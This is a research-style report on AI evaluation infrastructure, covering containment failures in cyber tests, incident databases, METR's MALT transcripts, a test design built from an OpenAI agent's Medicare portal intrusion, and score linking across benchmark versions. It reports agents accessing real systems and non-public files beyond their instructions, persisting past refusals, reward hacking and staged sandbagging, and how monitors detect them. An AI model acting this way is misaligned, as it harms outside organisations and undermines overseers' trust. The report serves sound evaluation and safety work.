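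Having the intended solution made CAISI's reviewers much more reliable. In capture-the-flag challenges, the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Designers hide the string in so many ways that a reviewer who doesn't know the intended solution will mistake legitimate work for a trick. CAISI had to collect solutions in whatever form each benchmark supplied them, such as code repairs, scripts or written explanations. It suggests that benchmark developers distribute solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format so that every evaluator doesn't have to repeat this work.

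But if a reviewer model can easily read a solution, a model in training can learn it just as easily, and an agent could come across it during a test. In CAISI's own tests, agents found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that someone had left within their reach. CAISI therefore suggests that developers release solutions only on request or make them harder for automated tools to collect.

Even a solution shared on request can leak to AI developers. If the reviewer models run on their developers' servers, the evaluator sends those developers the solution every time it checks a transcript. A leak does more damage to a collection of ranges than to a task bank. One leaked solution compromises a thousandth of a 1,000-task bank, but AISI had only two ranges in May 2026. Because ranges are so scarce, the custodian should probably keep the solution and review other evaluators' transcripts itself,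 using models on its own hardware. Those evaluators would then have to trust its reviews, but they can at least use the same reviewing software. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with the technical group Meridian Labs.

### The containment duty

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs a model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the environment. For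 most of each of the six runs, the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. They had no barrier to break through, although press accounts described an escape.

Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in environments built by the same partner. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no others as serious. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular said that no model had broken out of a sealed environment and that no problems remained unresolved.

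Anthropic found its incidents in late July, but the earliest dates from April. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, so a custodian can't rely on victims to report a leak. Spot checks would not have helped much either, since reading a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts would have given about a 6% chance of seeing even one of the six runs. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run would have taken far less work. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet path and live monitoring of the logs among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

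The prompt needs checking as well, because a false statement in it can do harm. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, which gave them a reason to dismiss evidence that a target was real. One model treated the 2026 date on its machines as proof that the setting was staged. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

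Anthropic also regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This view favours Anthropic, which trained the models, and it fits some runs better than others. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that it had reached a real system, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

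One of the fictional targets shared its name with a real company's website. A custodian can avoid this by checking every invented name, or by using the web addresses that internet standards reserve for testing. The reserved addresses are safer, but they make it obvious that the company isn't real, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently.

### One fault for everyone, or one repair

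Suppose ten evaluators each need a sealed environment, and anyone who sets one up has a 5% chance of leaving it open to the internet. If each evaluator builds its own, there is a 40% chance that at least one is open. If they all share one hosted by a custodian, the chance falls to 5%, but a mistake exposes all ten. The average number of exposed evaluators is the same either way. Sharing therefore improves containment only if the custodian makes fewer mistakes than the evaluators would, or finds them sooner.

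The Irregular cases give reason to doubt that either a specialist supplier or a larger number of users will catch faults. Irregular specialises in this work, yet three developers had incidents in tests with it. Having more users makes a fault more likely to be noticed only if those users check for faults, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July.

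Separate environments have failed too. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began in OpenAI's own ExploitGym environment. Another incident occurred when the firm Frontier Security tested the Kimi model with AISI's benchmark software. AISI has also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. These cases make it hard to argue that evaluators would be safer if each built its own environment.

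The maintenance work depends largely on whether the custodian hosts the environment or hands out copies. NIST already hosts tests in other fields. Its *AITE Overview* describes a programme that runs submitted models on unreleased data with common scoring. A host controls the network rules, so it can close an open connection for everyone at once. If the custodian hands out copies, each evaluator sets up its own network and may make mistakes in doing so. Faults in the tasks and scorers appear in every copy, but the custodian can fix them once and issue a new version.

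Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench closes several loopholes, but it helps only evaluators who install it. CAISI, which runs a non-public version with extra tasks, was still working to adopt it in December 2025. Old results also need checking. SWE-bench's maintainers had kept public logs of the runs submitted to their leaderboard, so when someone found that agents could see later repairs in a project's history, others could check how far this had affected the scores.

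Each evaluator should test containment for itself before every set of runs, even if a custodian hosts the environment. Evaluators also need a quick way to warn each other. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and notified Irregular on 27 July. Any other Irregular client with the same fault could have kept running tests for those four days.

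## Incident case collections: from a report of harm to a usable test

A quick warning can stop other evaluators from running a faulty test. But to learn whether a newer model would fail in the same way, or whether their own checks would have detected the failure, they need a prepared incident case, and few exist. The collections called incident databases hold three kinds of material: public reports of harm, catalogues of weaknesses and attacks, and labelled transcripts of misbehaviour during tests. Only the transcripts can be used with little or no change.

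### What the collections hold

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is the best-known collection of public reports. Editors review what the public submits. An event qualifies if an AI system "caused or nearly caused harm", according to Our World in Data. Each entry has a number, a date, a short description, links to news reports, and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims. Atherton (2026), who writes the database's round-ups, counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026, and entry numbers passed 1,700 that autumn. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* labels these entries by, for example, whether the harm was intentional and whether it happened before or after the system's release.

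The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find events in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out the events that involve AI. It holds thousands of these events, with labels such as the industry and the people affected. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it could have.

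MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS contains a few dozen case studies, some of real attacks and some of exercises by security researchers. Each breaks an attack into steps and matches every step to a standard list of techniques. Another non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, keeps the AI Vulnerability Database, which accepts documented failures of particular models, datasets or systems. Each entry names the affected product and classifies the failure under security, ethics or performance. The database separates general weaknesses from individual reports of them, so its size depends on which are counted. Both catalogues are more technical than the press-based collections, but ATLAS is mostly built around human attacks on AI systems, whereas the intruder in the best-known incidents of 2026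 was an AI agent.

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents, drawn from 21 models working on 403 tasks. METR (2025) built it because evaluators had begun using AI monitors to look for cheating and had no public set of known examples to check them against. Each transcript has labels for any misbehaviour and for whether a person reviewed it, and 4,426 include the model's reasoning. People reviewed 2,690 transcripts, finding 1,014 clean and 1,676 with some listed behaviour. METR presumes the other 8,229 are clean but expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong.

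METR had told the model to misbehave in 1,505 of the 1,676 positive transcripts. The other 171 arose unprompted, and most of these show reward hacking, which means getting a good score by ignoring the task's constraints. One agent, asked to make a model-training program run faster, skipped the training and handed in a link to the original model.

### Two uses for one case

An evaluator can put a new system in the rebuilt situation and see whether it repeats the old failure. The case can also test whether the evaluator's method would have caught that failure. This requires someone to give the evaluator the record of the original failure, mixed in with clean records, and see which ones the evaluator flags.

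METR used MALT in this way to test AI monitors. With the alarm threshold set so that 5% of clean transcripts triggered a false alarm, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. When misbehaviour is rare, however, most of such a monitor's alarms would be false. Among 10,000 runs of which 100 are bad, it would catch about 85 bad runs and raise 495 false alarms, which is roughly six of every seven alarms.

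The test may also have been easy for the monitors. METR found the natural reward hacking by looking for odd scores and searching for words like "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from AI classifiers. The collection therefore probably leaves out runs where an agent cheated but got an ordinary score and used none of those words. METR found no severe natural examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model delete the references to the instruction. METR says that these staged examples are often obvious, and that doing well on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

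It found that monitors needed the model's reasoning to detect sandbagging, but the reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking because the evidence was in the code. A case that a custodian collects without the reasoning may therefore be useless for checking some methods but perfectly good for others.

Evaluators also use labelled transcripts while building a method. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers wrote instructions for an AI reviewer, tried them on 100 randomly chosen runs, compared the verdicts with a small set that people had labelled, and revised the instructions over several rounds. This is sensible, but evaluators can't show that a method works using the same transcripts they tuned it on, so the custodian needs to hold back some labelled transcripts.

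Reading transcripts can't show whether an evaluator would have triggered the failure before the incident. Testing this requires either the original model, which the developer may not provide, or a stand-in with a deliberately planted flaw.

### Turning the Medicare case into a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

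Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal and wrote a file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

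OpenAI's accounts conflict on whether the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. The company's first email to the agency, on 10 September, reported no evidence that the model had done so. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The later account is presumably better informed, but the case record should include both, with their dates, because whether the model accessed credentials affects how serious the failure was.

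Other facts are missing. The government published 18 recommendations from its review but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). To rebuild the situation faithfully, a custodian would need the exact instructions, the agent's tools and limits, and the transcript. It would also want to know how many other runs met a similar barrier and stopped. OpenAI offered the agency "supporting evidence", so a fuller record exists.

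The wording of the instructions matters most. OpenAI's phrase "supposed to" could mean that the model broke an explicit rule or an assumption nobody had written down. Since these are different failures, the custodian should build two versions of the test, one that tells the agent to use only published material and one that leaves out that restriction.

The test needs sealed, imitation websites for two invented agencies. Their public tables should almost answer the question but omit the needed figure, because an agent that finds it on a public page has no reason to go further. The figure is in a non-public area, and the site clearly refuses access to it. The custodian shouldn't copy the portal's real weakness, because that could help someone attack a similar system and would make the test depend on knowledge of one flaw. The custodian can use an invented weakness instead, as long as it is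 easy to exploit.

The private area has to be easy to enter, because an agent that can't get in will stay out regardless of restraint. To separate inability from restraint, the evaluator can do a control run in the same environment, with one added sentence authorising the agent to enter. An agent that gets in with permission and stays out without it has shown restraint. If it never gets in, the test doesn't show whether it would have held back. The evaluator also has to test the model with the same safeguards it will have in use, since a public product with extra filters might pass where the internal version fails.

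A well-behaved agent would look for other public sources, then report that the exact figure isn't available and give the nearest published one. In The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*, Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, offers "persistence past a refusal" as a warning sign. It is useful for a monitor whose alarms a person will check, but too broad to be a scoring rule, because an agent that can't open one public table and downloads it from another public page has also persisted. The scorer has to look at what the next attempt was aimed at.

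The custodian also has to decide in advance which files are off limits. In a related episode, OpenAI's agents retrieved survey statistics from a Victorian health agency, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that material should have been accessible. A scorer can't settle that kind of question afterwards. With the boundary fixed, the scoring could be as follows:

| What the agent does | Result |
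|---|---|
| Never reaches the barrier | Void, run again |
| Meets the refusal and doesn't try to get round it | Pass |
| Tries to get round it and fails | Fail: attempted |
| Opens a non-public file | Fail: completed |
| Also writes or changes files on the server | Fail: severe |

The scorer should take this from the server's logs, because an agent's account may leave things out. A correct answer gets no credit if it came from a private file. Under these rules, the June agent would already have failed when it made its unsuccessful attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

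The test can reveal a serious problem in a model, but passing it is weak evidence that a rare problem has gone. If an agent passes 300 out of 300 runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and at that scale a failure far rarer than 1% could still happen often.

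An evaluator can use the same case to test how quickly its monitor flags a problem, by feeding in the transcript one step at a time and noting when the monitor responds. A monitor that flags the first attempt to get around a refusal gives staff a chance to stop the run. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the Medicare intrusion. In a separate incident in September, its monitoring flagged an agent's forbidden outside communication within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

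### Why the collections are a poor sample

The Medicare case almost didn't enter any collection. The Australian government hadn't detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face intrusion had prompted a search of old runs, so no journalist could have reported it earlier.

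For this reason, the press-based collections contain few failures from a developer's own training and testing. In the MIT classification, only 2% of the AI Incident Database's cases happened before the system was released. Fraud and deepfakes dominate. Of the 426 cases in the malicious-use category, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. An evaluator who chose test cases in proportion to the database would mostly test for deception by people and rarely for agents that exceed their instructions.

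Editors and newspapers also introduce distortions. Atherton explains that the May to July batch contains clusters of reports from Kosovo and on self-driving vehicles partly because of what the editors were searching for, and that some entries concern much older events. The AI Incident Database publishes charts of reporting delays and of the outlets that supply its reports, so readers can at least see this bias. The OECD's software isn't affected by editors' search habits, but it relies just as heavily on the press. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares grow, some rise and fall, and some decline. A decline could mean that there were fewer incidents or that journalists lost interest.

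Incident counts are unreliable even when the reporting is good. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, cites AI Incident Database figures showing a 50% annual rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. Use of AI also grew enormously in those years, so the rise can't show whether AI became more or less dangerous per use. Totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. For the Medicare case, even the billions of runs are the wrong denominator, because in most of them the agent was probably never refused. The useful figure would be the share of refusals after which an agent tried to get round the barrier, and only the developer could calculate it.

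Databases can partly handle duplicate reports. The AI Incident Database links five press reports to its single Medicare entry, and the OECD's software groups articles automatically. Deciding where one incident ends is harder. OpenAI listed activity at four Australian agencies, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* mentions three government websites, and the material taken from one of the four agencies appears to have been public anyway. This could be one incident or several, depending on the counting rule. The count hardly matters for testing, since a custodian needs only one good example of each kind of failure.

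Developers have started to publish more incident reports themselves. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new OpenAI disclosure framework. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times). Such reports could fill much of the gap in the press-based collections. But they make an open company look worse than a silent one, so nobody should rank developers by their number of entries.

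### Secret logs and published cases

A transcript of a real intrusion may contain the developer's internal tools, the victim's private files and a method that still works elsewhere, so both organisations have good reasons to keep it secret. The custodian could instead run an agent in the rebuilt environment until it fails, and use that transcript. It would be less authentic but safe to share, and the custodian would know exactly what had happened. METR faced a milder version of this problem with MALT and, to limit contamination, released only the 7,179 transcripts on tasks that were already public.

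Once a case is public, developers will train their models on it, and they should, because repairing a failure like OpenAI's Medicare one matters more than keeping the test clean. It is then hard to tell whether a model has learned to respect refusals or only to behave well around Australian health statistics. To check, a custodian can keep unpublished variants that have the same structure but different details, such as a land registry or a university archive in place of the health statistics. A model that passes the published case but fails the variants has learned only the example. Unlike an ordinary test question, the original case can't be kept secret from the developer whose model failed, because that developer always has the log.

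### What aviation does, and where the comparison fails

Aviation has a well-tested way of collecting reports of failures that nobody would otherwise hear about. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response.

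Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, funds the system but doesn't learn who reported. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the authorities to urgent hazards and publish many of the reports in a searchable database. A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA has received about two million reports.

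An AI equivalent would be most valuable for near misses, such as the agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare, which would probably never have become public without the Medicare intrusion. Since 2024, MITRE has run a small, similar scheme in which participating companies exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents.

The comparison with aviation fails in several places. A pilot can describe a flight from memory without asking the airline, and the controller may report the same event independently. With an AI agent, the evidence is in the developer's logs, and an employee who shares them may be breaking a contract. Removing names hides who was involved when there are many airlines and thousands of flights a day, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which one it was. The details that would identify the company, such as its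 tools and instructions, are also the ones a custodian needs to build a test.

Confidentiality also conflicts with the rights of the victim. Much of the Australian government's anger was about the lack of any notice until 10 September, four weeks after OpenAI had documented the intrusion. Whoever ran a confidential channel for AI incidents would have to tell the affected organisation at once, even if they concealed the developer's name from everyone else. Such a channel also wouldn't supply the missing denominators needed to calculate incident rates. NASA warns that its own voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

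Australia, by contrast, is planning mandatory reporting. Recommendation 3 of its review asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and Albanese has said it will come. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he wants legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a reporting law. HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which resembles the FAA's bargain with pilots. But the protection would go to the company, so an engineer who noticed a near miss the company preferred not to report would gain nothing from it.

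## Keeping scores comparable over time: anchor tasks and rescaling

An incident case becomes a weaker test once developers have trained on it, and so does any task that leaks. Custodians also repair faulty tasks and replace those that every model passes. The 2027 version of a test will therefore contain different material from the 2026 version. If the best score rises from 60% to 70%, the models may have improved or the test may have become easier.

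Examination boards have long had this problem. They can't reuse last year's exam, and this year's candidates may be stronger or weaker, so average marks don't show which exam was harder. One remedy is to put some of the same questions in both exams. If this year's candidates do no better on the shared questions but get higher marks overall, the new exam was probably easier. Statisticians can then adjust the marks for the difference in difficulty, which they call linking or, when the two exams are close equivalents, equating. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) presents a method for a series of exams taken by groups of differing ability. In an AI test, the anchor tasks serve as the shared questions.

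### Linking two versions with five anchors

The simplest way to link two versions uses the Rasch model, in which a model's chance of passing a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes the task half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. These rates come from a simpler version of the item response formula that custodians use to find worn-out tasks, which assumes that every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply.

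The model's predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose a zero point, often the average difficulty of the tasks. If next year's tasks are harder on average and zero is set the same way, it will represent a higher difficulty, and an AI system that hasn't changed will get a lower score.

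Mean linking measures the distance between the two zeros. The custodian takes the anchors' mean difficulty on the old scale, subtracts their mean difficulty on the new one, and adds the result to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. Here is an invented example with five anchors:

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | New difficulty if D has leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
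| B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| E | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Shift to add | | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With sound anchors the shift is 0.4, so a model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has 1.4 on the old one. Suppose D leaked between the two versions and now appears 1.5 units easier. The shift rises to 0.7, and the custodian overestimates every newly tested model's ability by 0.3. If a model's true chance of passing a task from the old version is 50%, the custodian will estimate it as 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 57%.

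Nobody would notice this error from the new results alone, because it adds the same 0.3 to every new model's score and shifts the new tasks' difficulties by 0.3, leaving the models' ranking unchanged. In comparisons with earlier years, it looks like progress by the whole field.

Using more anchors reduces the damage from a leak. With 20 instead of five, the same leak would add only 0.075, and the custodian would credit the model with 52%. But anchors have to stay in use, so a larger set keeps more old tasks in circulation, and anchors are probably the tasks in a bank most likely to leak.

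### Finding an anchor that has drifted

Anchor drift is a change in an anchor's difficulty relative to the other anchors. In the example, A, B, C and E each moved by 0.4 and D moved by 1.9. A custodian who used the median movement instead of the mean would have got the right shift without identifying the leak.

Real estimates are noisier. If 50 models each try a task once and about half pass, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about 0.28, and the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.4. That is small enough to detect a drift of 1.5 but not one of 0.5. With only 14 models, the standard error of the difference rises to about 0.76, and even a drift of 1.5 is borderline.

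A leaked anchor also distorts the link that the custodian uses to judge it. With the faulty shift of 0.7, the four sound anchors seem to have become 0.3 harder. Testers deal with this by linking, setting aside the most suspicious items, and linking again. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies this method to rankings at a single date, running three rounds to find items that are unexpectedly easy for one family of models. It scores each developer's models on items chosen without that developer's results. Custodians could take the same precaution when linking versions, since a leak may reach only one developer.

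*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) deals with banks that keep growing. Before linking, its method removes anchors whose difficulty estimates are not yet stable, then gives more weight to anchors with more responses. It also repeats the link for many plausible sets of difficulties, so that the final scores reflect uncertainty about the shift. The weighting makes statistical sense, but the anchors with the most responses may also be those that models have seen most often, so a custodian should compare the weights with the exposure log.

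These methods can show that a task has become easier, but not why. METR faced this question with Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the public tasks, which are about 15% of METR's total, changes most models' 50% time horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A drop that large looks like the effect of a leak. METR (2026) traced nearly all of it to RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had.

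Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR also noted that the model is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. If that explains the scores, removing the tasks would discard evidence of real progress. When a statistical test flags an anchor task, evaluators should therefore investigate before deciding whether to remove it.

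Comparing anchors with each other also works only while most of them are sound. If four of the five had leaked and become 1.5 easier, the median shift would be 1.9 and the one good anchor would look faulty. This could easily happen, because custodians tend to store anchors together and evaluators run them together. In that case the custodian can use reserve tasks. No model has tried these, so they have no difficulty on the old scale, but the custodian can place them on it by running an old model whose ability is known and whose training ended before the leak.

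Old models can replace anchor tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links parts of a benchmark by having every model answer every item, which is rarely feasible with human examinees. A frozen model also stays the same from one year's test to the next, but it can be hard to keep available because developers withdraw old models.

### METR's change of task suite

METR had to rely on old models when it replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1 in January 2026. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time of 53 others, mostly because tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, about 102 of them unchanged. METR then re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major harness changes.

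| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes in version 1.0 to 5 hours 20 minutes in version 1.1. That change is small relative to the uncertainty, since the 95% interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes in the old version and is 170 to 729 minutes in the new one. METR says the new values generally fall within the old intervals. But the changes were systematic, with horizons falling for older models and rising for newer ones. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was 54 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 in version 1.0 and is 91 times in version 1.1. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from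 165 days to 131.

A single shift can't reconcile the two versions. On METR's logarithmic scale, a shift multiplies every horizon by the same factor, but GPT-5's horizon rose by half between versions while GPT-4's fell. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line through seven models measured on both versions and found a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), whereas a pure shift would give a slope of 1. At 1.21, a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one.

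A custodian linking versions like these has to estimate a stretch as well as a shift, which takes more data. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10% would need about 31 models tested on both versions, assuming the same noise and the same spread of abilities. Choosing models that cover the whole range of ability would reduce that number. METR's seven models include two versions of GPT-4 at the bottom and none between them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon is at least six times longer.

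In the same update, METR changed its harness from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It ran several models with both harnesses, so the effects of the new tasks and the new harness can be separated. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, it had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The new tasks therefore raised o3's estimate with either harness, and METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

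On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve puts a strong model's 50% point at a longer task, so the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also showed how sensitive the result is to the curve's shape by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the curve became steeper.

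METR had kept the results of each attempt, so it could make the March correction without rerunning any model. However, the suite is still called Time Horizon 1.1, so the same model's January and April values can differ by up to a fifth under the same label. Custodians should number versions of the analysis as well as versions of the tasks.

### Human completion times as the fixed scale

METR did not use anchor tasks to join its two versions, because it measures difficulty in human working time. Its curve has almost the same form as the Rasch model:

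P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve, which METR fits separately for each model. The difficulty, log *t*, is based on human times rather than other models' results. An hour means the same in every version, so the human times are the calibration artifacts that keep the scale fixed. But a leak doesn't change *t*, so it lengthens the model's horizon without lowering the task's difficulty rating.

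METR gets most of its times by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under the same instructions as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR believes its times are generally longer than an expert would need at work, because its contractors know nothing about the project beforehand. A constant bias does little harm to comparisons over time. If METR hired more experienced people next year, though, new tasks would seem easier than equivalent old ones. It could check for this by having new contractors attempt a few old tasks for every version.

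The scale is weakest for the longest tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In version 1.0, it had measured six of 14. The measured share fell from 43% to 16% when the leading models were becoming good enough for the long tasks to matter most.

METR finds that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore plausibly take four hours or 64. These errors don't cancel out, since some tasks are at the top of the list only because somebody overestimated them. METR thinks that allowing for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. When it counted every task longer than eight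 hours as eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

More timings would make the existing scale more accurate. On METR's estimate of the noise, four successful timings of a task instead of one would narrow the 80% range from a factor of about 2.7 to about 1.6. Getting four for each of the 31 long tasks would take at least 992 hours of skilled work, plus the hours spent on failed attempts. Paying for this seems reasonable for a shared asset, but much less so for one non-profit that expects to outgrow the tasks soon. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, and it would still need longer tasks to extend the scale.

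### Linking benchmarks through the models they share

Epoch AI links many benchmarks through models tested on more than one, so its scale extends past the ceiling of any single benchmark. Suppose model X scores 88% on benchmark A and 27% on benchmark B. By the Rasch formula, X is two units above A's difficulty and one unit below B's, so B is three units harder than A. If model Y was tested only on A and model Z only on B, and both scored 50%, then Z is three units ahead of Y, although they have no benchmark in common.

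Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, in work that Google DeepMind funded. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They gave each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, and left out models with three or fewer results. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Choosing a different benchmark as the fixed point changed the results very little.

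Because Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score, their method can't identify individual leaked tasks. They checked whether models look stronger on benchmarks that developers advertise. The difference was 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the recent rate, and could have been due to chance.

The method now produces a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which calculates uncertainty in a more elaborate way. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Two models now fix the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

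Past values can change when Epoch publishes a new edition, even for models that nobody has retested, because Epoch fits all abilities and difficulties together. In the example with benchmarks A and B, suppose another model takes both and its scores suggest a gap of two units instead of three. The best estimate of the gap falls to about 2.5, and Z loses half a unit. New benchmarks probably cause many such revisions. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, on which few models have scored well so far.

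The fixed points can change as well. When Epoch launched the index, 150 stood for GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, according to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch now takes a model's best score on each benchmark across all its settings, so 150 stands for GPT-5's best results. Suppose those results would have earned 152 on the launch scale. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet still at 130, Epoch would have to shrink the gap between the two models from 22 points to 20, and a model formerly at 163 would drop to 160.

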